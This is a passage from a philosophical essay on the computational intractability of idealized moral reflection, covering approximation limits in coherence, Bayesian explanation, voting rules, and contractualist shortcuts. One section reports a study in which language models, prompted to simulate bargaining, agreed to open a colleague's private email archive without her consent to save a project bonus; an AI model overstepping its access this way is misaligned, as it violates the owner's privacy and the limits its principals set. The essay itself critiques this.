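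The same trick works for coherence if one element, such as E, is privileged. Each new element is linked by a single positive constraint to the view Nora is asking about, so every best division gives it the same verdict as that view. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to match even 51% of the verdicts in a best division, although one can guarantee 87.8% of the best score on average.

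These are again worst-case results. A method may get most verdicts right for most people, but nobody can infer this from its guaranteed score.

### Approximate explanations

An ideal adviser who reasons from evidence may face the same difficulty. A common task is finding the *most probable explanation* of some observations, meaning the most likely combination of states for everything she hasn't observed.

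Kwisthout's *Structure Approximation of Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* gives an example that can be pictured as an alarm with ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The alarm always sounds if all the switches are on, sounds 99% of the time if all are off, and never sounds otherwise. If it sounds, the probability is about 50.3% that all the switches are on and about 49.7% that all are off. The second-best explanation is therefore almost as probable as the best but disagrees with it about every switch. An explanation with nine switches on and one off agrees with the best about nine of the ten, yet it is impossible.

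Kwisthout also proves that it is NP-hard to find the value of even one variable in the most probable explanation, even if the method can choose which variable to report. His proof turns a list of three-way judgments into a network in which each question can have the answer "yes", "no" or "neither". Answering "neither" to everything has a tiny probability, lower than that of any consistent set of "yes" and "no" answers, and mixing "neither" with the other answers is impossible. The most probable explanation therefore contains only "yes" and "no" if the judgments are consistent and only "neither" if they aren't, so the correct answer to any one question shows whether they are consistent.

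Answers that come in degrees are easier to get roughly right. On a five-point scale from "forbidden" to "required", the middle answer is never more than two points off. But Kwisthout shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for finding these explanations can guarantee an average error smaller than one point minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows.

Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner often respond to intractability by saying that people only approximate the calculations. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that this is not enough. Finding an explanation with nearly the highest probability is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches any fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Approximation algorithms that run quickly and perform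 well do so because their inputs have some feature that makes the problem easy, such as a network close to a tree.

This seems right, and it applies equally to idealization. Anyone who claims we can approximate an ideal adviser's conclusions should identify such a feature in the person's situation.

### Approximating a voting rule

In voting theory, we can treat an approximation of a voting rule as a new rule and judge it on its own merits, rather than as a flawed copy of the original. *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2014) takes this approach to Dodgson's rule, which picks the option needing the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner.

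Dodgson's rule has two well-known flaws. A rule is *monotonic* if a winning option still wins after someone moves it up their ranking. Dodgson's rule isn't, because moving the winner up past option X can push X down next to option Z. Z may then need only one swap to overtake X instead of two, which can be enough for Z to win. A rule is *homogeneous* if replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies never changes the result. Dodgson's rule fails this test because of its rounding effect.

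Caragiannis and colleagues ask how closely a rule without these flaws can follow Dodgson's. The ratio is the largest factor by which the new rule can overstate the number of swaps an option needs, so 1 would be perfect. The last column gives the value of each ratio they prove for an election with ten options.

| Properties of the new rule | Growth of the ratio with m options | Polynomial time? | Ratio for ten options |
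|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | always 2 | no | 2 |
| Monotonic | log m | yes | 5.7 |
| Monotonic and homogeneous | m log m | yes | 63 |

No monotonic rule has a ratio below 2, however much computation it uses. The rule that achieves 2 selects Dodgson's winners, plus any option that would have won under Dodgson's rule before some voters moved it up. Moving one option up leaves a rival at most one fewer option to pass in each ranking where the rival has to climb. This can at most halve the number of swaps the rival needs, so the ratio is no worse than 2. Among polynomial-time rules, the logarithmic growth in the second row is also the best possible, under standard assumptions about complexity.

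Requiring homogeneity reduces accuracy much more. Suppose X only ties with many of its rivals and needs 60 swaps to beat them all, while Y loses narrowly to one rival and needs two swaps. After each voter is replaced with 1,000 copies, X still needs at most 60 swaps, because one extra vote is enough to break a tie, but Y needs about 1,000. A homogeneous rule has to choose the same winner in both elections, so its choice will be far from the best in at least one of them, regardless of computing power.

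The last row uses Nicolaus Tideman's simplified version of Dodgson's rule. It adds up the margins by which each option loses and picks the option with the lowest total. For the nine relatives, the totals are 1 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so A wins again. The rule is quick to compute and avoids both flaws of Dodgson's rule. Like every approximation with a finite ratio, it also elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because such an option needs zero swaps and any multiple of zero is zero.

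A new rule with near-optimal scores may still elect a different winner from the old one. In *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2009) prove that any reasonable approximation of Dodgson's full ranking is NP-hard. Even telling whether an option comes first or is among roughly the last √m of m options is NP-hard. For Young's rule, approximating the scores within any ratio is NP-hard.

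The 2014 paper replies that the ranking is hard to approximate only when the options have very similar scores, so it hardly matters which one wins. This is convincing if closeness to being a Condorcet winner is all that makes an option good. But lending money and offering a spare room are very different actions, even if their scores differ by a single swap.

It is more honest to treat an approximation as a new rule than as the old rule with a small error, but the new rule then needs its own justification. Tideman's rule has one, but the incremental algorithm for coherence doesn't, since its verdicts depend on the order in which Nora considers her views, and nobody would choose that on purpose. In psychology, Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham similarly recommend revising an intractable theory instead of adding heuristics to it.

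### When scores track verdicts

A good score is better evidence for a verdict when the best solution is well ahead of the others. Nora's best division scores 19, and no other division scores more than 17. A method that guaranteed at least 90% of the best score would have to return the best division, since 90% of 19 is 17.1.

In large networks, the best division rarely scores much higher than the next best, because reversing a minor verdict often barely lowers the score. If Nora had another view linked only to W, with a weight of 1, the best division would score 20, and the same division with that view reversed would score 19. Measuring the margin for each verdict separately is more useful. This means comparing the best score with that verdict to the best score with the opposite one.

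Nora can sometimes do this without finding the best division. Suppose she accepts a, the judgment that she should keep the deathbed promise. If she rejects b, she violates the constraint between E and b, which is worth 5. If she accepts b, whatever she decides about P violates a constraint worth at least 3, and whatever she decides about W violates another worth at least 2. In both cases she loses at least 5 of the 22 points, so she can't score more than 17. If she finds a division that scores 18 or more, she therefore knows that every best division rejects a.

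For larger networks, semidefinite programming can compute such a ceiling in polynomial time by finding the best arrangement of arrows. If the ceiling for accepting a view is below the score of some division that rejects it, the best division must reject the view. The ceiling is at most 1/0.878 times the true maximum, and trying enough random planes will almost certainly find a division that scores about 0.878 times the best score for the opposite verdict. The test therefore works whenever the best score with the wrong verdict is less than about 77% of the best score with the right one. This makes verdicts with wide margins tractable, even though the general problem is not. Nora's margins are too narrow for this guarantee, but the test might still succeed.

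A verdict is also more likely to be reliable if all the near-optimal solutions share it. Nora's three divisions that score at least 17 don't agree on any of the four open questions. But the relatives' three rankings with 13 or fewer disagreements (A, B, C; B, C, A; and B, A, C) all put B above C. The relatives can therefore be fairly confident that helping with job applications is better than offering the spare room, even if they are unsure where lending money ranks.

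To test whether near-optimal solutions to a larger problem agree on a verdict, a program could run a search from many random starting points and compare the results. Agreement among the runs is weak evidence, because they might all miss the same good solution. A stricter test is to fix the opposite verdict and search for the highest score compatible with it. If the search finds a near-optimal solution, the verdict is in doubt. If it finds none, one may still exist, unless an upper bound on the scores compatible with the opposite verdict is too low to be near-optimal.

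A verdict should also survive small changes in the weights, since nobody knows exactly how strongly one view supports another. A single extra calculation can test this for every combination of errors up to a chosen size. To allow for errors of 20%, Nora lowers the weight of every constraint that her best division satisfies by 20% and raises the weight of every constraint it violates by 20%. No other combination of errors within that limit is worse for the best division compared with any rival, so if it still wins, it would win under all of them. It scores 15.2 and its closest rivals score 14.8, so it passes. With errors of 30%, it loses by 13.3 to 13.7. The verdict is safe only for errors below 25%, which is not very reassuring, because a weight of 5 is already 25% larger than a weight of 4.

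Random errors do less damage than the worst combination of errors. If each of Nora's seven weights is equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, the same division is still the single best one in about 78% of cases. The corresponding test for the relatives' election is to change a few votes. If one of the four people who rank the options A, B, C switched to B, C, A, the best ranking would become B, C, A, and lending the money would fall from first place to last.

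## What is lost morally when an ideal is approximated

Counting an approximation's wrong verdicts doesn't show how bad each mistake is or who suffers from it. Even a right verdict may lose some of its authority when it is approximated, if that authority was supposed to come partly from the way a person reached it.

### Coming closer to an ideal

When we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting as many as we can may be the wrong choice. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this for economies in 1956. Their *theorem of the second best* shows that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for its best possible state, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river usually produces less than competing firms would. Breaking it up brings the economy closer to perfect competition, but may also increase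 the pollution.

Extrapolated volition has several conditions too. Suppose we rate two things about Nora from 0 to 10: how good she is at spotting bad arguments (x) and how many arguments she has heard (y). Arguments help her only if she can judge them, so the value of her conclusions might be

V = 100 − (x − y)² − (10 − x) − (10 − y)

The ideal is 10 for both, which gives a value of 100. If Nora's judgment is stuck at 4, the value is only 58 when she hears every argument (y = 10), but 88 when she stops at y = 4 or 5. An extrapolation that gave her all the arguments without improving her judgment would fully meet one of the ideal's conditions but leave her with worse conclusions than if she had heard fewer arguments.

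Robert Goodin applied the theorem to political ideals in 1995, using the example of a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, she may prefer a one-year-old black Jaguar, which meets none of her three conditions, to a new silver Toyota, which meets two. David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of assuming that meeting more of an ideal's conditions is always better. David Wiens argued in 2020 that the theorem's mathematics doesn't depend on its economic interpretation, and that the theorem also applies when philosophers choose moral principles, not just when governments implement them.

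But the theorem only removes a guarantee, and approximations may still work well in many cases. Julia Staffel's 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts* examines when coming closer to ideal rationality is beneficial. Suppose Nora is 70% confident that her brother will repay a loan and 50% confident that he won't. She would then pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if he repays and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if he doesn't. Exactly one bet will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. The nearest coherent credences are 60% and 40%. If she moves halfway there, to 65% and 45%, her certain loss falls to 10 cents. She also becomes more accurate in either case, with the sum of her squared errors falling from 0.34 to 0.325 if he repays and from 0.74 to 0.725 if he doesn't.

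If Nora lowers only her first credence, from 70% to 50%, she becomes perfectly coherent, but her squared errors rise to 0.5 if her brother repays. She can count on the benefit only if she moves towards the nearest coherent credences. With many connected claims, the nearest coherent credences are hard to find, since even checking whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-hard.

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) answer the objection that real people can never reach an equilibrium. They treat it as an ideal and count getting closer to it as progress. Getting closer is possible because most of its requirements, such as simplicity and the fit between theory and judgments, come in degrees, though consistency does not. They add that even an imperfect theory can give some understanding of its subject, as superseded scientific theories do.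 This is a good defence if the aim is understanding, but Nora also has to act on her theory, and a half-improved theory could recommend something worse than the habits it replaced.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose a program predicts what 1,000 people would want after reflection. It is right 95% of the time for the 900 with common outlooks and 55% for the 100 with unusual ones, or 91% overall. A second program is right 90% of the time for everyone. The first has the better average, but over 200 questions it makes about 10 mistakes for each typical person and 90 for each unusual one. The unusual people can reasonably complain that the first program serves them badly just because most people are not like them.

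Shortcuts often have this effect because they save effort by treating different people as if they were the same. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), analyse the problem as a trade-off between two uses of limited computing power. *Moral breadth* is the number of people or groups that a reasoner represents separately, plus the number of connections between them. *Moral depth* is the number of steps ahead she traces consequences. If we set the constants in their simplest model to 1, a calculation with breadth b and depth H takes b × (1 + H) units of computation. With 120 units, she can look 11 steps ahead at a breadth of 10, but only one step ahead at a breadth of 60.

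The example is an online community with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions cause resentment, which fades slowly. The table shows the value of each policy, where higher is better.

| Steps considered | Sanction only the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
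| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector, which is the worse policy in the long run. A moderator who looks much further ahead but represents the extremists and the connector as a single group has to treat all three alike, so she can't choose the best policy. Kanwal and colleagues call the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one *moral regret*, and it is about 0.32 in both cases.

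That figure doesn't include the connector's complaint. The model's measure of value depends only on how polarized people are and how much they disagree, so sanctioning someone who isn't an extremist counts as bad only if it makes the community more polarized. The moderator could add a penalty for unfair sanctions, but to apply it she would first have to distinguish the connector from the extremists.

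Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that ethical theories are strategies for different budgets. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists consider a few people's objections in great depth. They offer this as a caricature, and it helps explain how people with the same values can disagree. But they calculate regret from the sum of everyone's welfare. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one person for a larger sum rejects that ideal rather than approximating it badly.

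Designers can reduce unequal error by measuring accuracy separately for each group and setting a minimum, even if average accuracy falls. More information about individuals also helps. When Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed over a thousand Americans, models given the interviews showed smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than models given only demographic descriptions. A minimum protects only the groups that someone thought to measure, though, and a person can be unusual in a way that no category captures.

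Kemeny's rule overrules minorities even when a program computes it exactly, so only the extra harm they suffer when the rule is approximated counts as a loss from approximation.

### One grave wrong

Suppose a program answers 10,000 questions about what to do and gets only one wrong, by giving a woman's address to her violent former partner. If every question is worth one point, the program loses 0.01% of its score. The other 9,999 answers don't make up for the mistake, because most of their benefits go to other people and she had a right to the program's protection.

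Giving more points to rights offers them only limited protection. If a score adds up separate points for each right that a plan respects, a guarantee of 90% of the best score protects a particular right only if that right is worth more than 10% of the points, and at most nine rights can be worth that much at once.

A designer could instead forbid certain acts outright. Kanwal and colleagues represent rule-based ethics this way, giving any plan that breaks a rule a value of minus infinity. This can save computation, because the reasoner doesn't have to compare forbidden plans. But as the reasoner considers more people and looks further ahead, more rules apply, and there may be no permitted plan left. If Nora must help her brother, keep his secret and tell her husband about the money, she faces the same conflict as before. Finding a plan that obeys many rules at once can be as hard as 3-SAT.

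Checking a single plan is much easier than finding the best one. A program can therefore use any shortcut to propose a plan, then test it against a short list of absolute prohibitions. As long as some permitted plan is available, such as doing nothing, the program never has to break a prohibition. It may choose a mediocre plan, but it won't give out someone's address if it recognizes that the list forbids this.

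### Skipping the procedure

Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two views of what justifies a person's beliefs in reflective equilibrium. On the *consequentialist* view, the quality of her final state justifies them, and the steps matter only as a means of reaching it. (Someone can hold this view about justification without being a consequentialist in ethics.) On the *proceduralist* view, her beliefs are justified because she followed the right rules, whatever the result. Their model mostly reflects the consequentialist view, and Beisbart and Brun think the question needs much more work.

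Consequentialists and proceduralists disagree about what a shortcut loses. Suppose a program searches every possible state and gives Nora one with the highest score. A consequentialist would see no loss, and perhaps a gain, since Nora might have got stuck in a worse state on her own. A proceduralist would say she hasn't yet justified the result. Because the step-by-step procedure misses many of the best states, a perfect search could easily give Nora a view she couldn't have reached by following the rules from where she started.

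Criminal trials show why the procedure might matter. Even if a program could predict every jury's verdict perfectly, convicting a defendant on its prediction would deny him the chance to answer the case against him. Similarly, if Nora refuses her brother a loan because a program predicts she would refuse after years of reflection, she can't explain her refusal to him or respond to his objections. She may also fail to notice when the reasons for refusing no longer apply.

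A program could restore some of this by showing Nora how to get from her present views to the result. Beisbart and Brun say that descriptions of the process can be *reconstructions*, which show how someone could have reached a state through a series of adjustments, rather than recipes. The program could find the state by any method, then give Nora a series of steps to examine and reject if she disagrees. This won't satisfy a proceduralist if no permitted series of steps leads from Nora's own views to that state. Beisbart and colleagues prove that every best state can be reached from some set of initial commitments, but those may not be hers.

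### Reasons for the person who loses out

When two equilibria tied, a coin toss decided whether Nora would break her lunch date to save a child. When her views about the loan kept cycling, whether her brother got the money depended on the day the program stopped. He could fairly ask why he should accept that. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is permissible if we can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that only reasons connected with the interests of the people affected count towards such a justification. The fact that the program stopped on day 365 is not such a reason, so it can't help justify the result to her brother.

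Beisbart and Brun defend reflective equilibrium against the related objection that it doesn't lead everyone to the same result. They argue that ties between positions, and results that depend on the order of reflection, are problems for every theory of justification. Physicists, for example, have several rival accounts of quantum mechanics, each better than the others by some standards. This is a good answer for beliefs, since two physicists can each be justified in holding a different account. It works less well for decisions such as whether Nora's brother gets the loan, where only one of the options can be carried out.

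If two claims are really tied, a lottery can be fair. Nora could tell the person who loses that both claims were equally strong and had the same chance. She can't say this if she simply ran out of time, because one claim may have been stronger and more thinking might have shown it. Her reason then has to be that more thinking would have taken too much time. Fixing the order and the stopping time before anyone knows whom they will favour also helps, because it stops people from choosing the order that gives the result they want, though it doesn't make the result correct.

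### Choosing a shortcut by stakes and cost

If Nora stops deliberating because it takes time and effort, she should deliberate for longer when more is at stake. Resource-rational contractualism turns this idea into a general method. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a theory of how people make moral judgments, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends a version for AI systems. The ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they were rational and had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. Since such negotiations are impossible, a reasoner chooses among shortcuts to the same agreement.

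Both papers define the agreement using John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximizes the *product* of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving them all to the second person produces the largest sum, $20, but the first person would never agree. The product is largest when each gets five, since 5 × 10 = 50. If either person gained nothing, the product would be zero, so this ideal gives some protection against sacrificing one person for the total.

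The shortcuts vary in how people reach the agreement and in what it covers.

| | One case | How much each person's welfare counts | A general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People really negotiate | Those affected meet | A health agency sets priorities | A legislature passes a law |
| Someone simulates the negotiation | Virtual bargaining: what would they agree to? | Would they feel that I value them enough? | Universalization: what if everyone did this? |
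| Someone reuses an old result | Precedent | Weights from earlier agreements | An existing rule |

Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest scoring each method by the expected product of the parties' gains, minus the time and effort the method takes, and choosing the method with the highest score. Suppose Nora wants to borrow an absent neighbour's ladder. She can follow the rule against taking other people's things, which takes 1 unit of time and effort, or simulate bargaining by working out what the neighbour would agree to, which takes 5. If she follows the rule, neither of them gains anything, so the rule scores 0 − 1 = −1. If she needs the ladder only to rescue the neighbour's frisbee from her roof, with gains of 1 for Nora and 3 for the neighbour, simulated bargaining scores 3 − 5 = −2, and the rule is the better method. If she needs it to stop a leak that threatens both houses, with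 gains of 5 and 6, simulated bargaining scores 30 − 5 = 25 and is the better method.

This formula is flawed because its result depends on the choice of units. If Nora measures everything in units a hundred times smaller, the product for two people becomes 10,000 times larger but the cost only 100 times larger. Simulated bargaining then wins even for the frisbee, by 29,500 to −100, although only the units have changed. Taking the square root of the product would fix this for two people, but it would require a common scale for their gains, which Nash's solution doesn't need. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as just one way to make their idea precise.

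They also tested the idea on four language models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The main test had 120 easy cases, in which breaking a rule would do more harm than good, and 120 hard ones, in which breaking it would benefit everyone. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a project and its team's $1.2 million bonus pool by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who can't be reached. One prompt told the models to follow rules, and another told them to simulate bargaining. A third told them to simulate bargaining only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule. A fourth just asked for an answer.

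Following rules used little text and worked for the easy cases, but often failed on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was nearly perfect on both but used the most text. Choosing between the two methods was usually accurate, used more text than following rules but less than bargaining, and most clearly helped o4-mini, the smallest model. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it followed rules or simply answered, but agreed when it simulated bargaining or chose between the two methods.

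These results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on harder cases, but they are weak evidence that its answers are morally better. The researchers set the correct answers according to mutual benefit, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. The bargaining prompt told the models to maximize mutual benefit and ignore any earlier assumptions about rights, so a high score mostly shows that the models followed instructions.

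The bargaining prompt also told the models to assume that their answer might set no precedent, which is questionable for an AI system that many people use. If every assistant opened private archives whenever it predicted that the owner would agree, Chloe could no longer rely on her archive being private. Universalization might therefore give a different answer from virtual bargaining, and a method for choosing shortcuts has to account for such conflicts as well as the effort each shortcut takes.

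There is some evidence that people adjust their effort to the stakes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that higher stakes led more people to use a more demanding method instead of following a general rule. They found mixed evidence that language models do the same.

### Objections to the bargaining ideal

Some losses remain even if the reasoner chooses shortcuts perfectly. Nash's solution gives less to people who would be badly off without an agreement, because their bargaining position is weak. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. They suggest that bargaining over rules for a whole society might lead to more equal treatment, since people would sometimes be in a strong position and sometimes in a weak one, or might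 not know which to expect. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that when people are in unequal positions, the theory also needs principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

Animals and future generations can't bargain. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining ordinary moral judgments about them. An AI system that followed the theory would also have a practical problem, because the product of gains includes only the parties to the agreement. Someone would have to decide who else to count and who would speak for them.

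Renegotiation may also fail to produce agreement. Levine, Chater and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of people revising broad rules, such as complete isolation, to allow sensible exceptions. In *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei argue that the pandemic is evidence against the theory, because group identity, confirmation bias and emotion kept people divided as their moral views changed. Simulated bargainers could be free of these influences, but they might then reach an agreement that the real people would reject.

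Another critique, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computing power alone does not determine which method people use. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues respond to the commentaries by revising parts of the theory.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues point out that the method of choosing shortcuts doesn't depend on contractualism. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with *global consequentialism*, which judges everything, including rules and habits of thought, by its consequences. A utilitarian could weigh stakes against effort in the same way, using total welfare instead of the product of gains. Her ideal would give all ten tokens to the second person, and so would a perfect shortcut.

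## Whether intractability counts against an ideal

Approximating an ideal makes sense only if the ideal is right in the first place, and someone might take its intractability as evidence that it isn't. If nobody can work out what Nora's ideal adviser would want, perhaps the adviser's wishes were never the standard for what she should do. This argument has three premises:

1. A moral standard must be one that people can follow.
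2. People can compute only tractable functions.
3. The output of ideal reflection is an intractable function of a person's actual views.

The conclusion is that the output of ideal reflection is not the moral standard. The premises entail this only if "follow" means working out what the standard requires. But Nora could also do what her adviser would want through luck, habit or good advice, none of which takes much computation.

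### Criterion and decision procedure

Critics of act utilitarianism made a similar argument long before anyone applied complexity theory to ethics. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and critics objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences. Eugene Bales replied in 1971 that this objection confuses a *criterion* of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, with a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing them. A utilitarian can believe that only consequences make acts right and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating.

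In 1984 Peter Railton described a husband, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife when she seems depressed, although the fare might have done more good helping to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. But a man who always calculated would probably be a worse husband and friend, so Juan's habit of putting his wife first may do more good over his lifetime.

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius simulated how much computation such habits can save. Their programs faced ten situations, each with several possible actions worth between −40 and 40 points. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. Another made the comparison once and stored the best action as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the program with rules used a twentieth of the computation. The rules worked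 so well because the same ten situations kept recurring and the program could safely try even the worst actions, whereas Nora can't refuse her brother, see what happens, and then go back and lend him the money.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected in 1997 that a criterion can still require the impossible. Some series of chess moves would beat the world champion Anatoly Karpov, and an ordinary player is physically able to make each of them, but it would be odd to say that she can beat him. If people ought to do only what they can, she has no duty to win. Similarly, Nora can lend the money or refuse, but she may not be able to reliably choose the option her adviser would want. If she guesses, she has an even chance of getting one yes-or-no decision right, but only about one chance in a million of getting 20 right. Defenders of the criterion can reply that she isn't to blame for guessing wrong, even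 though she did the wrong thing.

Bernard Williams worried that if most people do better by following simple rules, a small elite might keep the true theory to itself, an arrangement he called "Government House utilitarianism". In an extreme case, things would go best if nobody believed the theory. Such a theory is called *self-effacing*, and Stenseke mentions act utilitarianism as the usual example. A self-effacing theory could still be true, but it would be no use to anyone deciding what to do.

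The demand that people be able to follow a standard is most convincing for public decisions. John Rawls required that citizens be able to know the principles of justice and to see that their institutions satisfy them. If an election used Kemeny's rule and nobody could rule out a better ranking, the losers would have to take the result on trust. This is a good reason not to use the rule in elections, even if Kemeny's ranking is the fairest.

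### When reflection determines what is good

The distinction between criterion and decision procedure is easiest to apply if reflection only detects what is good, as a watch shows the time. It is harder to apply to many of these theories, on which the output of reflection constitutes what is good for a person.

These theories can still use the distinction. There could be a fact about what Nora's adviser would want even if nobody can calculate it, just as there is a definite number of primes below 10^100.

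These theories lack a way to choose a decision procedure. A utilitarian can partly check a rule of thumb by looking at the results of following it, but Nora has no such check on whether sleeping on a decision or asking a friend brings her closer to her adviser's wishes. She has to assume that moderately good reflection usually agrees with ideal reflection, and the approximation results give reason to doubt this in hard cases.

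An unreachable output also fits badly with one of the main attractions of these theories. Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good can't be something that has no appeal for her, though he required only that it would appeal to her if she were rational and fully informed. His theory meets this condition, but if Nora can never get close to being rational and fully informed, her good might never appeal to her as she actually is.

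Proceduralists think that a person's views are justified because she went through the right process. For them, the criterion and the decision procedure are the same, so they can't appeal to the distinction between the two, and a process that nobody can finish can't justify anyone's views. They could avoid this problem by requiring only steps that people can take, such as resolving a conflict between two judgments whenever they notice one. Nobody would then have to find the best end point, so the difficulty of finding it wouldn't matter.

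### What people can compute

Christopher Cherniak argued in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* that philosophers expect too much logic from people. An ideally rational person would draw every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. A minimally rational person draws some of the useful ones, and Cherniak thought this was enough to count as having beliefs. In one of his examples, a man knows that flames ignite petrol and doesn't want to die, but holds up a lit match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He has the beliefs he needs to see the danger but doesn't connect them in time.

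Cherniak also used complexity theory. He imagined a computer that could check each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in 20 billion years, it couldn't finish the table for 138 independent propositions. This shows that nobody checks their beliefs with a full truth table, but it doesn't show that checking them is impossible. Ordinary software handled formulas with 4,048 yes-or-no questions in the tests of repeated belief revision described earlier.

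Psychologists have used the same idea to constrain theories of the mind. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) examines the claim that human mental capacities are limited to what is computationally tractable. One version of the thesis defines "tractable" as solvable in polynomial time. In her dissertation, van Rooij argues that this definition is too strict and could exclude correct theories, so she allows any problem that is fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice. She presents the thesis as a way to narrow down theories before testing them, not as a replacement for experiments.

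The main support for the thesis is that brains are finite and people often respond within seconds. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2019), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, also review some experimental evidence, from research on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another's beliefs. In several cases, the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version survives. In one case of social reasoning, the problems people find harder are not the ones that complexity theory ranks as harder.

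The thesis, even if true, concerns only the functions that people's minds compute. People can also use computers, work in groups and spend years on a question. A philosopher who proposes ideal reflection as a standard doesn't claim that anyone's brain carries it out, so the thesis counts against the standard only if people must be able to apply it by themselves.

Stenseke extends the idea to ethics in the *Moral Tractability Thesis* (2024), which holds that tractability also limits moral thought and behaviour. The argument for it relies on the general thesis about the mind, not on new experiments about moral judgment. Stenseke suggests that psychologists could use it to rule out theories of how people make moral decisions. It could also help determine whether someone who acted wrongly was careless or faced a problem that was too hard for her. This second use is promising, because if the best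 way to reconcile Nora's views is one of 10^30 possibilities, she isn't at fault for missing it.

Stenseke also thinks philosophers should revise a moral theory if following it takes more computation than people can manage. This applies only to the extent that the theory is supposed to guide people's actions, so someone who offers ideal reflection purely as a criterion can accept the Moral Tractability Thesis without changing the ideal.

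A theory that is easy to follow may still be hard to find. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three accounts of how people manage to act sensibly: they make the best use of limited computing resources, they rely on a collection of simple rules, or their minds consist of specialized modules. All three accounts rely on evolution to supply the right shortcuts, and Rich and colleagues prove that finding those shortcuts is intractable too. Something similar could happen in ethics. If Nora could adopt or ignore each of 100 simple rules, she would have about 10^30 possible codes of conduct to choose from. She could easily follow any one of them, but she couldn't compare them all. She may still find a good code, because good codes could be common even if no fast method always finds the best one.

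### Hard problems and the people who face them

Many idealization procedures are intractable in the worst case, but a particular person's views may not be a hard case. This distinction mattered in a dispute about vision. In 1989 John Tsotsos proved that one way of recognizing objects is NP-hard. The task is to decide whether some set of pixels in an image matches a target closely enough, without knowing in advance which pixels to compare. Tsotsos concluded that the number of steps must grow exponentially with the number of pixels. As van Rooij explains, Paul Kube replied with a method whose number of steps grows only as the square of the number of pixels, multiplied by the highest brightness level. The problem is therefore hard only when brightness can take enormous values. For 10,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels, Kube's method takes about 26 billion steps, while the number of possible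 sets of pixels has 3,011 digits.

Moral views may have similar features. Coherence is easy to compute for someone with few conflicting views, and exhaustive search is enough for a short list of questions. If intractability disqualified an ideal, ideal reflection could be the standard for a neighbour whose opinions rarely conflict but not for Nora, whose opinions conflict more. It is hard to believe that a theory of what is good for people applies only to those for whom coherence is easy to compute.

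Small features don't always make a problem manageable, though. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) points out that calling a fixed-parameter method efficient takes judgment. If the feature k equals 10, a factor of 2^k is only 1,024, but a factor of 2^(2^k) has 309 digits. Polynomial-time methods can be impractical too. With ten questions, a method that takes n^100 steps is hopeless, while one that takes 2^n steps finishes almost at once. Tractability is therefore a poor guide to what people can follow.

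The argument also makes ethics depend on an open question in mathematics, since the objection to many of the idealizations would disappear if P = NP. Someone could reply that what people ought to do often depends on what they can do, and that mathematics limits what they can do. But people can't use an algorithm before someone discovers it, so on this view a false moral theory could become true because a computer scientist published a faster algorithm.

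### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

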